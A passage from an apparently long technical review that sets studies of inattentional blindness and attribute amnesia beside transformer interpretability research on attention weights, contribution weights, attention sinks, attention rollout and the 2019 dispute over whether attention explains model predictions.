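Wolfe and colleagues' main evidence that people drop items too early comes from an experiment in which people searched photographs of objects for three particular objects (such as one specific shoe) and three categories (such as any fruit). People missed more of the category targets. When the particular objects were made much more common, people missed category targets at seven times the rate of particular ones. Their explanation is that recognising a particular shoe takes less time than deciding that something is a fruit. As people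 get used to quick decisions, they shorten the timer, which then cuts off slower decisions. Someone could select a lemon and drop it before working out that it counts as fruit.

This explanation assumes that people selected both kinds of target equally often, which Wolfe and colleagues did not measure directly. They argue that there is no reason to think selection favoured the particular objects. But they also say that knowing what a target looks like guides attention towards it, and people knew exactly what the shoe looked like. People may never have selected some of the lemons they missed.

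Their account does explain why people are so surprised by what they missed. People get a rough impression of the whole scene even without selecting anything, and the visual system fills it in with whatever is most likely to be there, so they feel that they have seen everything.

There are at least two possible explanations for why the radiologists didn't report the gorilla. They may have spent the 547 milliseconds checking white spots near it, since at 20 items a second that is enough time to check about eleven. Or they may have attended to the gorilla but moved on before they had enough evidence for something so unlikely. The eye tracker would record the same thing in both cases.

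### Six kinds of failure

In response to this account, Nartker and colleagues proposed the six ways of failing to see that the driver and the motorcyclist illustrated earlier. They accept that the mechanism may be right but ask what exactly a person has failed to do. The table applies their six answers to a radiologist who looked at the gorilla and said that nothing was there.

| Failure | What it would mean for the radiologist | What would be evidence for it |
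|---|---|---|
| No registration | Early visual processing of the gorilla was blocked | The gorilla affects no response of any kind |
| No conscious experience | The visual system processed the gorilla outside awareness | The gorilla affects other responses, and the radiologist cannot tell that it was there |
| Degraded experience | The radiologist saw a dark smudge | The radiologist can tell that something was there but not what it was |
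| Not noticing | The radiologist saw the gorilla without its standing out as anything | No agreed test, since it is disputed whether this can happen |
| Loss from memory | The radiologist saw the gorilla and then lost it | An immediate question gets a better answer than a later one |
| Lack of confidence | The radiologist suspected something odd and kept quiet | Reports become more frequent when a wrong "yes" costs less |

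If a person looks at something for two fixations, the first of these explanations is unlikely, because it usually depends on something changing during an eye movement. The others all remain possible, including degraded experience, because inattention may blur what a person sees even when they look straight at it.

Several of these failures can happen together. Nartker and colleagues added trials with no unexpected object to the usual experiments and found that people were reluctant to say they had noticed something. Those who said they hadn't could still guess some of the object's features better than chance. The researchers suspect that inattention weakens what people see and makes them cautious.

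### Evidence that people never saw the object

It is hard to tell whether people see an unexpected object and then forget it. The memory may already be gone if researchers ask afterwards, but when people are told in advance to report anything unexpected, they look for it and inattentional blindness mostly disappears. Ward and Scholl (2014), in *Inattentional blindness reflects limitations on perception, not memory*, avoided these problems by misleading people about what to expect.

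This had already happened to Scholl. While helping to run an experiment, he was watching the screen for a red cross, didn't see one and decided that the program must have a bug. His colleague had switched to trials with a green triangle, and Scholl hadn't noticed the triangle.

In Ward and Scholl's experiments, people counted how often some moving letters crossed a line. On the fourth trial, an extra shape, such as a cross, drifted across the screen for five seconds. The researchers kept only people who missed it, until they had two groups of 100. They then told these people about the shape and showed it twice more. On the last trial, one group saw the same shape again and the other saw a new one. In the second experiment, people also had to press a key the moment they saw anything unexpected.

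| Missed the shape on the last trial | New shape | Familiar shape |
|---|---|---|
| Asked as soon as the shape had gone | 29 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Told to press a key at once | 13 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

Some people in the second experiment may have ignored the key because they no longer considered the shapes unexpected. Ward and Scholl therefore analyzed separately those who had already pressed it for a familiar shape. Of these, about 12% missed the new shape and about 1% missed the familiar one.

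Forgetting doesn't easily explain this. People had five seconds to press the key, so anyone who could see the shape would have had to keep forgetting it while it was still on the screen. *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, a conference abstract, reaches the same conclusion from an experiment with 300 trials per person. The extra items worked as cues, and the researchers tested whether the cues people said they hadn't seen affected them in the same way as the cues they had seen. If people had briefly seen the items and then forgotten them, the effects should have matched.

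It is less clear that wrong expectations are the cause. The abstract attributes the misses to a lack of attention, because people kept missing items that appeared on half of all trials. The results of Barnhart and Goldinger's coin experiment are also hard to explain by wrong expectations. In that experiment, 34 students first watched three videos in which the coin stayed still, which should have taught them to expect no movement. Yet only 6 of them missed the coin's slide, compared with 18 of 33 students without the practice. Barnhart and Goldinger think that practice made the task easier and left the students with spare attention.

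Ward and Scholl's results don't rule out that some people half-saw the new shape but weren't confident enough to think it worth reporting. People were asked to keep their eyes on a central point, and the shape passed right behind that point, so most people who missed the shape were probably looking at or very near it for part of the time. Ward and Scholl can't confirm this because they ran the experiments online without an eye tracker.

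### Drivers who looked at a motorcycle and forgot it

People may well forget things that matter to their task, even if they never see the gorilla. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, had drivers approach a crossroads in a real car inside a driving simulator, with one vehicle coming from each side. The researchers first found how far away traffic had to be for each driver to pull out half the time, then used that distance. As the driver began to pull out, the screens went blank and the researchers asked what vehicles had been there.

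Drivers failed to report the motorcycle on 8 of 60 occasions (13%) in one experiment and on 16 of 90 (18%) in another. They failed to report a car once in the first experiment and three times in the second. The drivers expected traffic and had to check for it, so these were not cases of inattentional blindness as Hults and colleagues use the term.

In the second of these experiments, the drivers wore eye-tracking glasses. Of the 16 who missed a motorcycle, five had never fixated it and 11 had. Robbins and colleagues compared each of those 11 occasions with one on which the same driver had reported a motorcycle. They found no reliable difference in dwell time or in the number of fixations on the motorcycle (1.09 when it was missed and 1.36 when it was reported). But after looking at a motorcycle that they then failed to report, drivers made more large head movements (1.55 against 0.64) and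 took longer to pull out (2.2 seconds against 1.0).

Robbins and colleagues suggest that these drivers saw the motorcycle and then forgot it. A driver would typically look at the motorcycle, then at the car on the other side and then at the road ahead. The later views may have overwritten the first in short-term memory.

A comparison of 11 drivers can detect only large differences in gaze. The extra head movements could also have resulted from missing the motorcycle, if drivers who expected two vehicles and had registered only one kept looking for the second. Robbins and colleagues reply that the drivers mostly followed the usual order of looking left, right and ahead.

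Distance is another possible explanation. The vehicles were travelling at 30 miles per hour, so if the drivers who missed the motorcycle had looked at it 1.2 seconds earlier than the others, it would have been about 15 metres further away and harder to make out. Robbins and colleagues found that misses were unrelated to the distance at which each driver was willing to pull out, but that is not the same as how far away the motorcycle was when the driver looked. Forgetting is a plausible explanation of some of these misses, but Robbins and colleagues say they can't be certain that the drivers had processed the motorcycles they fixated.

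They propose teaching drivers to say "bike" whenever they see a motorcycle, because the spoken word should survive later head movements better than the image does. This could also serve as a test, since drivers can say "bike" only if they have noticed the motorcycle. If many looked at one and said nothing, the problem would be perception.

### Information that people use and do not store

People can also fail to report something they have certainly seen and used. Chen and Wyble (2015), in *Amnesia for Object Attributes*, call this attribute amnesia. They briefly showed people one letter among three digits and asked where the letter was. According to *What is Forgotten in Attribute Amnesia*, people did this for 155 trials and were right 96% of the time. Then, without warning, Chen and Wyble asked which letter it had been and offered four choices. Only 25% answered correctly, which is no better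 than guessing, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Paying Attention Doesn't Mean You'll Remember What You Saw* notes. Once people knew the question might come, they could answer it.

In *Attention with or without working memory*, Fu, Guan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people failed the surprise question because they had found the letter without identifying it. They asked people to find an even number among odd ones. People couldn't tell that a number was even without identifying it, but they still failed the surprise question. They also failed it when they had unlimited time to look at the target in the centre of the screen, and when they had picked out the target by moving their eyes to it.

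People most likely never stored the letter properly, because they needed it only for an instant. The surprise question might instead have wiped out the memory, since people have to stop and read it, but Fu and colleagues describe two experiments that count against this. In one, people had to hold a colour in mind for a moment before using it to find a target, and they could often name it when asked unexpectedly. In the other, the colour appeared together with the targets, so people used it without having to hold it in mind, and they mostly couldn't name it, though the surprise was the same. *Attribute amnesia reflects a lack of memory consolidation* likewise reports that the effect nearly disappeared when people had to keep the information for a short time.

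The effect has limits. People remember where the target was much better than what it was. *Attribute amnesia is greatly reduced with novel stimuli* reports another limit in its title. The experiments also use dozens of near-identical trials, unlike most of what people do outside a laboratory, although Fu and colleagues mention a study in which people sorted real cards into odd and even and then couldn't name the number on the last card.

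Both attribute amnesia and Robbins and colleagues' explanation of the motorcycles belong under "loss from memory" in the table, but they are different problems. Robbins and colleagues propose that the driver stores the motorcycle in memory and then loses it, so fewer head movements should help. In attribute amnesia, the person never stores the letter, and a warning about the question is enough to fix this. The warning changes what people keep in memory, much as the expected test did in Tversky's experiment.

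### Why a longer gaze record would not settle it

Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked the radiologists about the gorilla only after they had finished reading the scan. A radiologist who never selected it, one who took it for a meaningless dark patch and one who noticed it and forgot could all have looked at it for half a second and then answered "no". More precise eye tracking would not distinguish these cases. Researchers have come closest to locating the failure by changing something other than gaze, such as when they asked the question or whether people knew it was coming.

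Researchers also need to know how often people report things that weren't there. Barnhart and Goldinger note that in one early experiment, people often claimed to have seen an extra object when there had been none. But when Kuhn and Findlay digitally removed a falling cigarette lighter from a video of a magic trick, no viewer claimed to have seen it fall, although 40% correctly guessed that the magician had dropped it.

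Inattentional blindness is especially hard to study in this way because each person can usually provide only one trial. Once people have noticed a gorilla or answered a question about one, they start to look out for others, so Hults and colleagues count any later trial as a test of divided attention. Robbins and colleagues could compare how a driver looked at a motorcycle he missed with how he looked at one he reported. In gorilla studies, researchers have to compare different people, who may differ in where they look, how cautious they are and how well they remember.

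## Theory: what an attention weight leaves out

Researchers can record every weight, vector and hidden state in a transformer and so calculate what a head does with each token, whereas psychologists have to infer what happened between a person's fixation and their answer. The mathematics shows that an attention weight alone does not determine how much a token adds to a position, and that a token can remain available to the model while no head is attending to it.

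### Weight, length and direction

A head applies its linear map to the sum of its weighted value vectors. Applying the map to each value vector before adding them gives the same result, so the head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $\tilde v_j$ is the token's projected value vector, meaning its value vector after the linear map. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this form to show what a heatmap of weights misses. If a head puts a large weight on a very short vector, the token adds almost nothing.

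Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\|a_{ij}\tilde v_j\|$, and tested this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put remarkably large weights on the marker that separates two stretches of text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these markers contributed little, because their vectors $\tilde v_j$ tended to be short wherever their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75) but hardly any more weight (0.06).

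Length still leaves out direction, and vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore define a token's contribution weight as

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot a_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

A token's contribution weight is its attention weight times the length of its value vector relative to the combined output, times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The contribution weights at a position add up to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. A negative weight means that the token's value vector points away from the combined output.

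Suppose that a head at the end of "Marta parked in Lyon and flew to Oslo. Her car is in" attends to three tokens, with these made-up values in two dimensions:

| Token | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Relative length | Cosine with output | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marta" | 0.80 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.18 | −0.96 | −14% |
| "Lyon" | 0.15 | (4, 0) | 7.39 | 0.96 | 107% |
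| "Oslo" | 0.05 | (0, 3) | 5.54 | 0.28 | 8% |

The weighted vectors are (−0.08, 0), (0.60, 0) and (0, 0.15), so the output is (0.52, 0.15), with a length of about 0.54. A heatmap would show "Marta" as by far the brightest word. But setting the value vector of "Marta" to zero would change the output only to (0.60, 0.15), while setting that of "Lyon" to zero would change it to (−0.08, 0.15). The heatmap also couldn't show that "Marta" moves the output in the opposite direction to "Lyon". *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) illustrates the same problem with the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". The attention weights in the paper's sentiment model ranked "popular" as the most important word and could not mark "questionable" as negative.

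Contribution weights also leave information out. "Oslo" supplies all of the output's second coordinate but gets a weight of only 8%, because the measure counts only the part of each word's contribution that lies along the direction of the combined output. If a later layer responds only to the second coordinate, "Oslo" is the only one of the three words that affects it. A contribution weight therefore describes what attention passes on in one layer, which may differ from what the model uses.

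An attention weight also doesn't show how the other weights would change if its token were removed. If someone deletes "Lyon" from the text, softmax divides its 0.15 among the remaining tokens. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that transformers cannot represent the additive models that many explanation methods assume, in which each word adds a separate amount to the result. Any list of one score per word therefore probably only approximates how the words affect the answer.

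### Removal tests in four language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contribution weights identify important tokens better than attention weights do. They used four language models with seven or eight billion parameters each: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. The texts were school mathematics problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens.

For each head, they scored every token by the average weight it received from its own position and later ones. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. If the score is a good guide to importance, zeroing the top tokens should raise perplexity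 a lot and zeroing the bottom ones should raise it little.

The researchers compared four scores: the attention weight, the weight times the length of the value vector, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. On the mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in all four models at every removal rate, and attention weights generally did worst. Adding direction improved the results most. The order was much the same on the web pages, except for DeepSeek-7B when the researchers removed a small share of its top tokens. When they ranked tokens across all layers together instead of within each layer, contribution weights still did best in most conditions, but by a smaller margin.

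They also calculated how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains in LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Factors multiplied together | First token in the text | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 8% | 45% |
| Attention weight and relative length | 16% | 58% |
| Attention weight and cosine | 61% | 83% |
| Relative length and cosine | 73% | 2% |

The attention weight is only a rough guide to what a layer passes on. It explains less than half of the variation for later tokens, and only 5.5% when the first token is included. These percentages are not evidence that contribution weights are the right measure, because all three factors together would explain 100% by definition.

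In the removal tests, the researchers protected attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention but contribute little content. When they allowed sinks to be removed, taking out the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once. A collapse would normally count in favour of attention weights, because it means the highest weights were on tokens the model cannot do without. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat it as a fault, because the sinks carry no meaning. Both readings are reasonable, since the model depends on these tokens, but apparently not for information about the text.

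### Attention sinks

The most common sink is the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that this token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in LLaMA-3.1-8B the first token received 71% of the attention on average but made up 14% of the contribution.

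Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. When Llama-2-13B predicted the text of a book with only the 1,024 most recent tokens in its cache, its perplexity was 5,158. Perplexity fell to 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones, and was almost as low, at 5.60, when they replaced those first four with line breaks. Low perplexity evidently depended on keeping some tokens at the start of the text, but hardly on which tokens they were.

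According to Xiao and colleagues, sinks form because a head's weights must add up to 1, so the head learns to put surplus attention somewhere harmless. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head does almost nothing until an apostrophe appears.

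In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that some tasks require a softmax head to put nearly all its weight on a token with no content to report. The task is to output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model put substantial weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, the value vectors of those tokens would have to be close to zero. But then the model could not report their average at the trigger, because different tokens would have nearly the same value vector. So where the output should be zero, nearly all the weight must go to the start marker.

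For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model whose attention weights need not add up to 1. It solves the task with no weight on the start marker, which is good evidence that the softmax constraint causes the sink in this task.

Barbero and colleagues argue that having so many heads do nothing helps a model by limiting mixing, the spread of information between positions. Too much mixing can make the hidden states at different positions nearly indistinguishable. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the start marker.

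They also predicted that larger models would have more sinks, because deeper models mix more. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model put an average weight of at least 0.8 on the first token, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Small models they trained on stretches of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while models trained on the same amount of text in longer stretches had many.

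The experiment with Gemma is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing a marker that a model has always seen may break the model. In one of the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained, removing the marker raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. The training experiment is more convincing because they controlled the length of the text. The brake is also compatible with surplus storage, since surplus storage describes what a single head does when it has nothing to add, while the brake describes how the whole network benefits.

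Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue instead that sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the value vectors of tokens other than the first point slightly the same way, with an average cosine of about +0.2, and the first token's value vectors point slightly away from them, at about −0.2. A head usually gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens, and their contributions add up because their vectors share a direction. The sink's vector cancels some of the combined contribution.

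If they are right, a head can cancel its output more completely by keeping a little weight on other tokens. If the example had only "Marta" and "Lyon", with values of −0.1 and 4 along the same line, putting all the weight on "Marta" would give an output of length 0.1. Putting about 97.6% on "Marta" and the rest on "Lyon" would give an output of zero. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that outputs were shortest when the sink's weight was well below 1.

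These accounts predict different results when researchers set the sink's value vector to zero. If the sink is idle storage, little should change. Cunningham and Muça Cirone shortened the vector in steps in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both results in transformers that process images. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal, and setting these to zero changed little. Others had vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position that attended to them, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Setting those to zero changed the model's hidden states substantially.

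The two kinds of sink look the same in a heatmap. Cunningham and Muça Cirone changed all the heads in 29 layers at once, so the rise in perplexity could come from a minority of heads in which the sink is not idle, or from removing a constant that later layers have come to depend on. Su and colleagues report that what sinks add is nearly identical across positions and inputs. They also describe a GPT-2 model that developed no sinks when Sun and colleagues trained it with an extra learnable key and value in its attention. The experiment shows that the sink's vector matters. Active suppression, in which that vector opposes the others, is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

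Sinks also form differently in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to three interacting components, including the first layer's processing of position, and concludes that sinks have no single universal mechanism. Some newer designs add a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes one reason for a sink. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with such a gate, idle sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

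A sink might also hold information for later use. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts this idea of a sink as a staging area with the idea of a sink as a null position. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent arguments that sinks hold structured, global information. In a chat model, however, the first position can attend only to itself, so later text can't affect its hidden state, and a large weight on the first token can't mean that a head is reading a summary of the text there. Sinks at later positions, or in models that attend in both directions, could hold such a summary. But Fesser and colleagues found that replacing a broadcasting sink's value vector with the sink's vector from a different image changed the model's hidden states much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's vector. Even these sinks therefore seem to carry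 little information about the particular image.

### What a position holds after several layers

Attention heatmaps usually label each position with its original word. This is accurate in the first layer, but from then on each hidden state also contains information from other positions. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in the 12 layers of BERT by calculating how sensitive each hidden state was to a tiny change in each input token. The median share of the total sensitivity that came from a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

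A position's own token still had much more influence than most others, since the inputs averaged 58 tokens and equal shares would have been about 1.7%. But some other token had a larger share at 18% of positions after the sixth layer, and at 30% in the last two layers.

Brunner and colleagues also tried to recover each position's original token from its hidden state. They trained a linear map to turn hidden states back into input vectors, then looked for the closest match within the same input. Even in the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. Choosing among the few dozen tokens of one input is much easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary, but the result shows that mixing had not erased the original tokens. A hidden state can hold information about its own token and a good deal about the surrounding ones.

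A head in the middle of a network that attends to a position therefore reads this mixture, not just the word that labels it. In the example about Marta, an early layer might copy "Lyon" into the hidden state at "car". A later head at the final "in" could then get the answer by attending to "car". That head's heatmap would show a high weight on "car" and almost none on "Lyon", even though the head passed on "Lyon".

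Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed two methods for tracing such routes back to the input. Attention rollout starts by averaging the weights over the heads in each layer. Because a layer adds its update to the existing hidden state, the method also assumes that half of each position's content comes from the position itself:

$$\hat A = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

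Here $A$ is the table of averaged weights and $I$ is the identity matrix, which links each position only to itself. Multiplying these tables for all layers gives the total share that each input token has in each final position. Suppose "car" puts a weight of 0.6 on "Lyon" in the first layer, and the final "in" puts 0.5 on "car" in the second. Halving these weights gives 0.3 and 0.25, and their product is 0.075. If there is no other route, rollout gives "Lyon" a 7.5% share in the final "in", whereas the raw weight from "in" to "Lyon" in the second layer is zero.

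Attention flow, their other method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, which is 0.25 here.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Raw attention weights agreed fairly well with these changes in the first layer, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation was −0.11 in the third layer and only 0.29 in the last, where rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70. The improvement may not carry over to every task. In a model that classifies film reviews, all three methods had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.14 with another, gradient-based measure of importance.

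Rollout uses only attention weights, so it has the same problems of length and direction. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of how attention spreads influence, not as an exact account of how hidden states change. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout is biased toward the start of the text in models where each token attends only to earlier ones.

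Sinks can make this bias extreme. Suppose every position in a 32-layer model, the depth of LLaMA-3.1-8B, puts 70% of its attention on the first token in each layer. Rollout halves this weight, so in each layer 35% of a position's content appears to come from the first token and 65% from elsewhere. Over 32 layers, the share from elsewhere shrinks to $0.65^{32}$, or about one millionth. Rollout would then imply that the model had taken almost nothing from the rest of the text.

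### Different weights with the same output

Two different sets of attention weights can also produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional values of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A heatmap would highlight the middle token in the first case and the outer two in the second, but later layers would receive the same value in both.

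Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the text is long enough. Each value vector in a head has a fixed number of dimensions, $d_v$, which is 64 in BERT. If a text has more than $d_v$ tokens, some of their value vectors must be combinations of others, so the weights can change without changing the weighted sum of the value vectors. The new weights must also add up to 1, which raises the length that guarantees alternatives to more than $d_v + 1$ tokens. They can't be negative either, but softmax weights are always above zero, so at least a small shift is possible. The number of independent ways to shift the weights grows with the length of the text.

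The proof doesn't establish how large the shift can be. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are close to zero and may be able to decrease only slightly. The proof also doesn't show that the head could produce the alternative weights from its own queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) defines weights as ambiguous only if the head could have computed the alternative.

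The model did compute one particular set of weights, and researchers can read them directly. But the proof means that part of the pattern in a heatmap may have no effect on anything, and that we can't tell which part from the weights alone.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing that part mathematically and called the remainder effective attention. In the example with values of 1, 2 and 3, both sets of weights reduce to about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These no longer add up to 1, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that turns them back into proportions.

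In BERT, effective attention was identical to raw attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens and differed from it more as texts got longer. The large raw weights on the separator in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention. Kobayashi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the separator by measuring vector lengths.

### Low weights and stored tokens

In a chat model, the key and value for "Lyon" stay in the key-value cache no matter how little weight later positions put on them. A head at the final "in" can still read "Lyon" even if heads at "Her" and "car" put almost no weight on it.

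An attention weight measures how much one head in one layer attends to a given token from one position. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so when it processes the final "in", it computes 1,024 weights on "Lyon". It computes another 1,024 for the next token. A low value for one of these weights is weak evidence about the others, and none of them shows whether the information is still there. Similarly, a reader with an open book who isn't looking at a line now can still look at it later.

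The vectors at "Lyon" can encode more than the word itself, such as the fact that Marta parked there, but only if the model computed this from earlier words while processing "Lyon". Attention weights from later words to "Lyon" cannot add that fact to these vectors or remove it.

Low weights are more informative about whether the model passed something on. Attention is the only way for information to move between positions, so if a token's position contributed nothing to any other position, in any head or layer, it could not have affected the answer. To establish this, we would have to check every later position in every head and layer, not just an average over heads in one layer. We would also have to account for the lengths of the value vectors, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Even if we found no contribution, the information would still be in the cache for the next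 question.

This argument depends on the model keeping a separate entry for each token. It fails if the software deletes old entries to save memory, as in Xiao and colleagues' test, which kept only the 1,024 most recent tokens. It also fails for layers that never keep separate entries. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a design in which three of every four layers carry a fixed-size summary instead, and only the fourth can attend to the whole text. A fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of a text that keeps growing, so in those layers a token's information may be gone by the time it would be used.

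## Comparisons of attention weights with other measures of influence

The mathematics shows that a heatmap of attention weights can mislead. To find out how often this happens in trained models, researchers compare the weights with other measures of how much each word influenced the output, much as psychologists compare fixations with later memory. Most of the arguments go back to a dispute in 2019.

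*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that this dispute mostly concerned simple text classifiers called BiLSTMs, not transformers. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time, once in each direction, updating a running state and producing one hidden state per word. A single attention mechanism then weights these states and adds them up, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Each text therefore has just one set of attention weights, whereas BERT has 144. But the recurrent layers have already mixed information from different words into each hidden state before the attention mechanism weights it.

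### The case against attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both ideas on film reviews, news articles, hospital notes and several question-answering tasks.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The leave-one-out score is the change in the model's output when the word is deleted. The gradient is the sensitivity of the output to a tiny change in the word's input vector. They ranked the words of each text by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.34 means two rankings agree on the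 order of about 67% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

| Task | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.33–0.34 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.44 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
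| Questions about CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The ranges cover the averages for the two classes in each task. The simple encoder in the last column processes every word separately, so its hidden states contain nothing from neighbouring words. Its attention weights agreed much better with the gradients, and also better with leave-one-out scores, by about 0.375 on average. The mixing of information between words is therefore a likely cause of the weak correlations. In a BiLSTM, the weight on the position of "waste" applies to a hidden state that may contain information from the whole review.

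Kendall's τ may also understate the agreement. A long review contains many words that hardly matter, and their order in each ranking is nearly arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but argue that the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average.

To test the second idea, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text. For many texts, a typical shuffle changed the prediction little, even if one word had originally had a very large weight. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the output almost the same. In one scathing film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 (very negative) both times. Such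 weights were often easy to find. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words determine it.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the final layer, not how those states relate to the original words. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers. The researchers set the weight on one item to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

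In one set of models, the final attention mechanism weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. In 8% to 12% of cases across four datasets, erasing the most-attended sentence changed the model's decision but erasing a random sentence did not. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither changed it. Serrano and Smith suggest this is partly because the relevant information is spread across the text. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

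Serrano and Smith erased items in order, from the highest attention weight down, until the model's decision changed. If attention is a good guide to importance, this should take few erasures. It usually took fewer than erasing in a random order, but ranking the items by how sensitive the decision was to each weight often took fewer still. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the sensitivity ranking needed fewer erasures than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models with no encoder, which attend directly to the word vectors, attention did about as well as the sensitivity ranking or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention predicts importance "noisily".

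### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but disputed what the changed weights showed. One of their objections is that an explanation can be true without being the only one. A two-class classifier reduces a whole text to a single number, and the average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same number.

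They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model. The component that computes the weights is trained together with the rest of the model, and it might never produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternatives separately for each text, which gave them far more freedom than a single model has.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining objections concerned missing baselines. They trained models whose attention weights were all equal and compared their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, with those of models that had learned their weights. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.71 on the diabetes notes, but by less than 0.01 on the two news tasks and the film-review sentences. They dropped the news tasks, reasoning that attention does not explain a model's output on a task that doesn't need it.

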